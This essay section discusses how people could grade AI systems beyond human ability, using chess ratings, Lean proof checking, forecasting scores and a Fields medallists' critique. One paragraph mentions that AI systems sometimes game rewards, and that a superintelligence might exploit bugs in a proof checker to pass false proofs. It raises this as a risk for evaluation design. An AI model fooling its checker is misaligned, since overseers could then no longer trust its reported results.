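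A thought experiment shows that an observer can predict who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which is best, gives each a 5% chance. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same chances. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If only one move in 20 were good enough at each of 40 turns, RandomBlue would play all 40 good moves in about one in 20^40, or 10^52, games.

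A move that looks bad to an observer is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the observer has probably missed something.

An examiner who graded Deep Blue move by move would take points off for some of its best moves. The examiner could grade it fairly by the result of the game, because anyone who knows the rules can recognize checkmate. To grade a mind beyond their own, people need tasks whose results are much easier to check than to produce. In *How to measure the intelligence of AGI and/or ASI*, Mogi warned against requiring explanations, since a system that people could always follow would be limited to the range of human intelligence.

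Vingean uncertainty disappears in closed domains as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are often hard to find but easy to check, at least for a computer. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. A person who read one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need eight years to read it.

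People do have to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean can't tell whether it is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for any natural numbers a, b and c, and any power n of at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof and the system would get credit for a problem it hadn't solved.

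Some theorems are long even to state. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand its statement fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. At five seconds a line, a person could read them in a day, but checking them takes far longer. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the most unusual groups.

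The Yang–Mills result of October 2026 shows how people can grade a proof of this kind. OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the version in ordinary mathematical writing is 1,147 pages long.

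An outside committee of five experts examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, and that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The committee began by checking that the proof's definitions were the standard ones in physics and mathematics. At first the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The experts also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests, a fault that Lean, the proof-checking software, can't detect.

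Without such a committee, it is easy to give a system too much credit. In October OpenAI also released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Xena's post estimates that in about 38 of those cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper on a question open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes proof likewise covers a version of the equations with an outside force acting on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that mathematicians expect this version to be much easier than the Millennium Prize problem without such a force.

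The written proof can also differ from the one the computer checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found an estimate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper that assumes a certain function can be differentiated four extra times. The matching Lean theorem assumes five, so it is weaker. A valid Lean proof is strong evidence that a system can solve the formal problem, but not that its written explanation is correct.

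The checker also has to work when the system it is grading tries to fool it. Lean has had a bug that affected its ability to reject false proofs, and AI systems sometimes look for ways to get a reward without doing the task. A superintelligence might be better at finding such bugs than the people who repair them. Examiners can reduce the risk by running the proof through several independently written checkers.

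Proof checking works only for problems that people can state exactly, including those in mathematics and some software. Of Bostrom's three examples, it covers only part of scientific creativity and none of general wisdom or social skills.

### Forecasts that events decide

Forecasts about politics, business or science don't need an exact formal statement or an expert judge. The forecaster gives a probability, and the examiner waits to see what happens. A common way to score the result is the Brier score, where p is the forecast probability:

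penalty = (1 − p)² if the event happens, and p² if it doesn't

Forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.22. The examiner doesn't need to know the true chance or understand how the forecaster arrived at the forecast.

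The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters. If the bots outperform every person, the same method can still show which bot is best.

However, progress beyond human level may be hard to see in the scores, because outcomes depend partly on chance. In the example, no forecaster can expect a penalty below 0.21 without information that changes the odds. The better forecast has an advantage of only 0.01 per question, which luck can easily hide. Examiners would need more than 300 independent questions of this kind before the expected lead was twice the typical variation from chance.

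Forecasts also take time to grade. A superintelligence might give excellent advice about the next 30 years, but people would have to wait 30 years to find out. They could test it on questions about the near future first, but success on those would be weaker evidence about its long-term advice.

### Ratings with no human ceiling

A fixed test can't rank systems once they all pass it, as the best models nearly do on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In a contest, the difficulty comes from the opponent, so it rises as the players improve. The opponent can also create situations that no examiner thought of, so contests can help test systems on tasks nobody has listed.

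Chess players use the Elo rating system. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points that each will win, counting a draw as half a point:

rating gap = 400 × log10(points won / points lost)

*Chess and Informatics* lists two six-game matches that show how chess programs improved against human players. In 1978 the chess master David Levy won a ten-year-old bet by beating the program Chess 4.7, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion.

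| Match | Result | Rating gap from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Levy against Chess 4.7 (1978) | 4.5 to 1.5 | Person ahead by 191 |
| Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov (1997) | 3.5 to 2.5 | Computer ahead by 58 |

Six games give only a rough estimate, since half a point less for Deep Blue would have made the gap zero. But the same calculation works above and below human level. Suppose one program scores ten points against the best person for every point it loses, and a second program does the same against the first. Each 10-to-1 ratio corresponds to a gap of 400 rating points, so the second program is 800 points above the best person. The formula predicts that the person would score about 1% of the points against the second program, and the two don't have to play each other for the program to get its rating.

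Long chains of this kind can mislead. A single rating relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. But strategies in complicated games can form a circle, as the choices in rock-paper-scissors do. A program that does very well against other programs might also have a weakness that only an unusual opponent finds. The scale also has a limit if players approach perfect play, because nobody can play better than that.

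To rate general intelligence in this way, people would need contests in many fields, and they would have to decide which ones count. Contests with clear rules are the easiest to run. Two AI systems could compete to find and repair faults in each other's software, or negotiate over how to divide a sum of money. But if human judges pick the winner of a debate, the ratings may reward persuasion more than truth.

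### The Fields medallists' objection

Tasks chosen because they are easy to grade can be the wrong ones. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Terence Tao posted on his blog. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems. But they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding, and argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark.

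The medallists say the proxy used to work because solutions to famous problems reliably contained new insights, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified each solution for years, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has identified the new ideas or credited earlier work. The medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

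In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replies that what counts as understanding changes. His examples are computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Many people may have to work together to interpret what an AI system produces, as they already do with some human proofs.

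Whether or not Nguyen is right, a proxy can still rank systems. If two systems get the same problems, time and tools, and one solves far more, it is the better problem solver even if neither understands anything. The objection counts against inferring that a system understands the problems it solves. A famous result was good evidence of insight in a person, but an AI system may reach the same result in a different way, just as it may get the same IQ score as a person through different abilities.

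The ranking also needs the number of attempts. OpenAI's 722 papers form 372 families of results, and its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%. Someone who reads only a headline about the best results won't learn how often the model failed. Open problems are also hard to reuse as tests, because once a company publishes a solution, the next system can read it.

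People could grade understanding more directly by following the medallists' description and asking a system for an explanation that students can learn from. Teachers could then test the students on related problems. Examiners who could never have found the proof could still judge the results, though this test would take much longer than running Lean.

### People with better tools

Better tools raise the human baseline. In the extreme case described by Genewein and colleagues, experts who could use any technology could reach ASI level on any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the work. The limits of ten years and 2010 technology are meant to prevent this. They make the definition clearer, but they also make the test impossible to run.

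Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that uses this difficulty as a test. A system would count as ASI if it performed practically as well alone as with help from a large group of people. Testers could check this one task at a time by comparing the system's results with and without human partners. Nobody would have to give up modern technology or know how the system reached its answers.

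They prefer their original definition for two reasons. The alternative may set a much higher bar, because people using AI to extend their abilities might still contribute something long after a system had outperformed the experts of 2010. It could also give the impression that such a system would make people obsolete, when people would still have to use it to produce results they find worthwhile.
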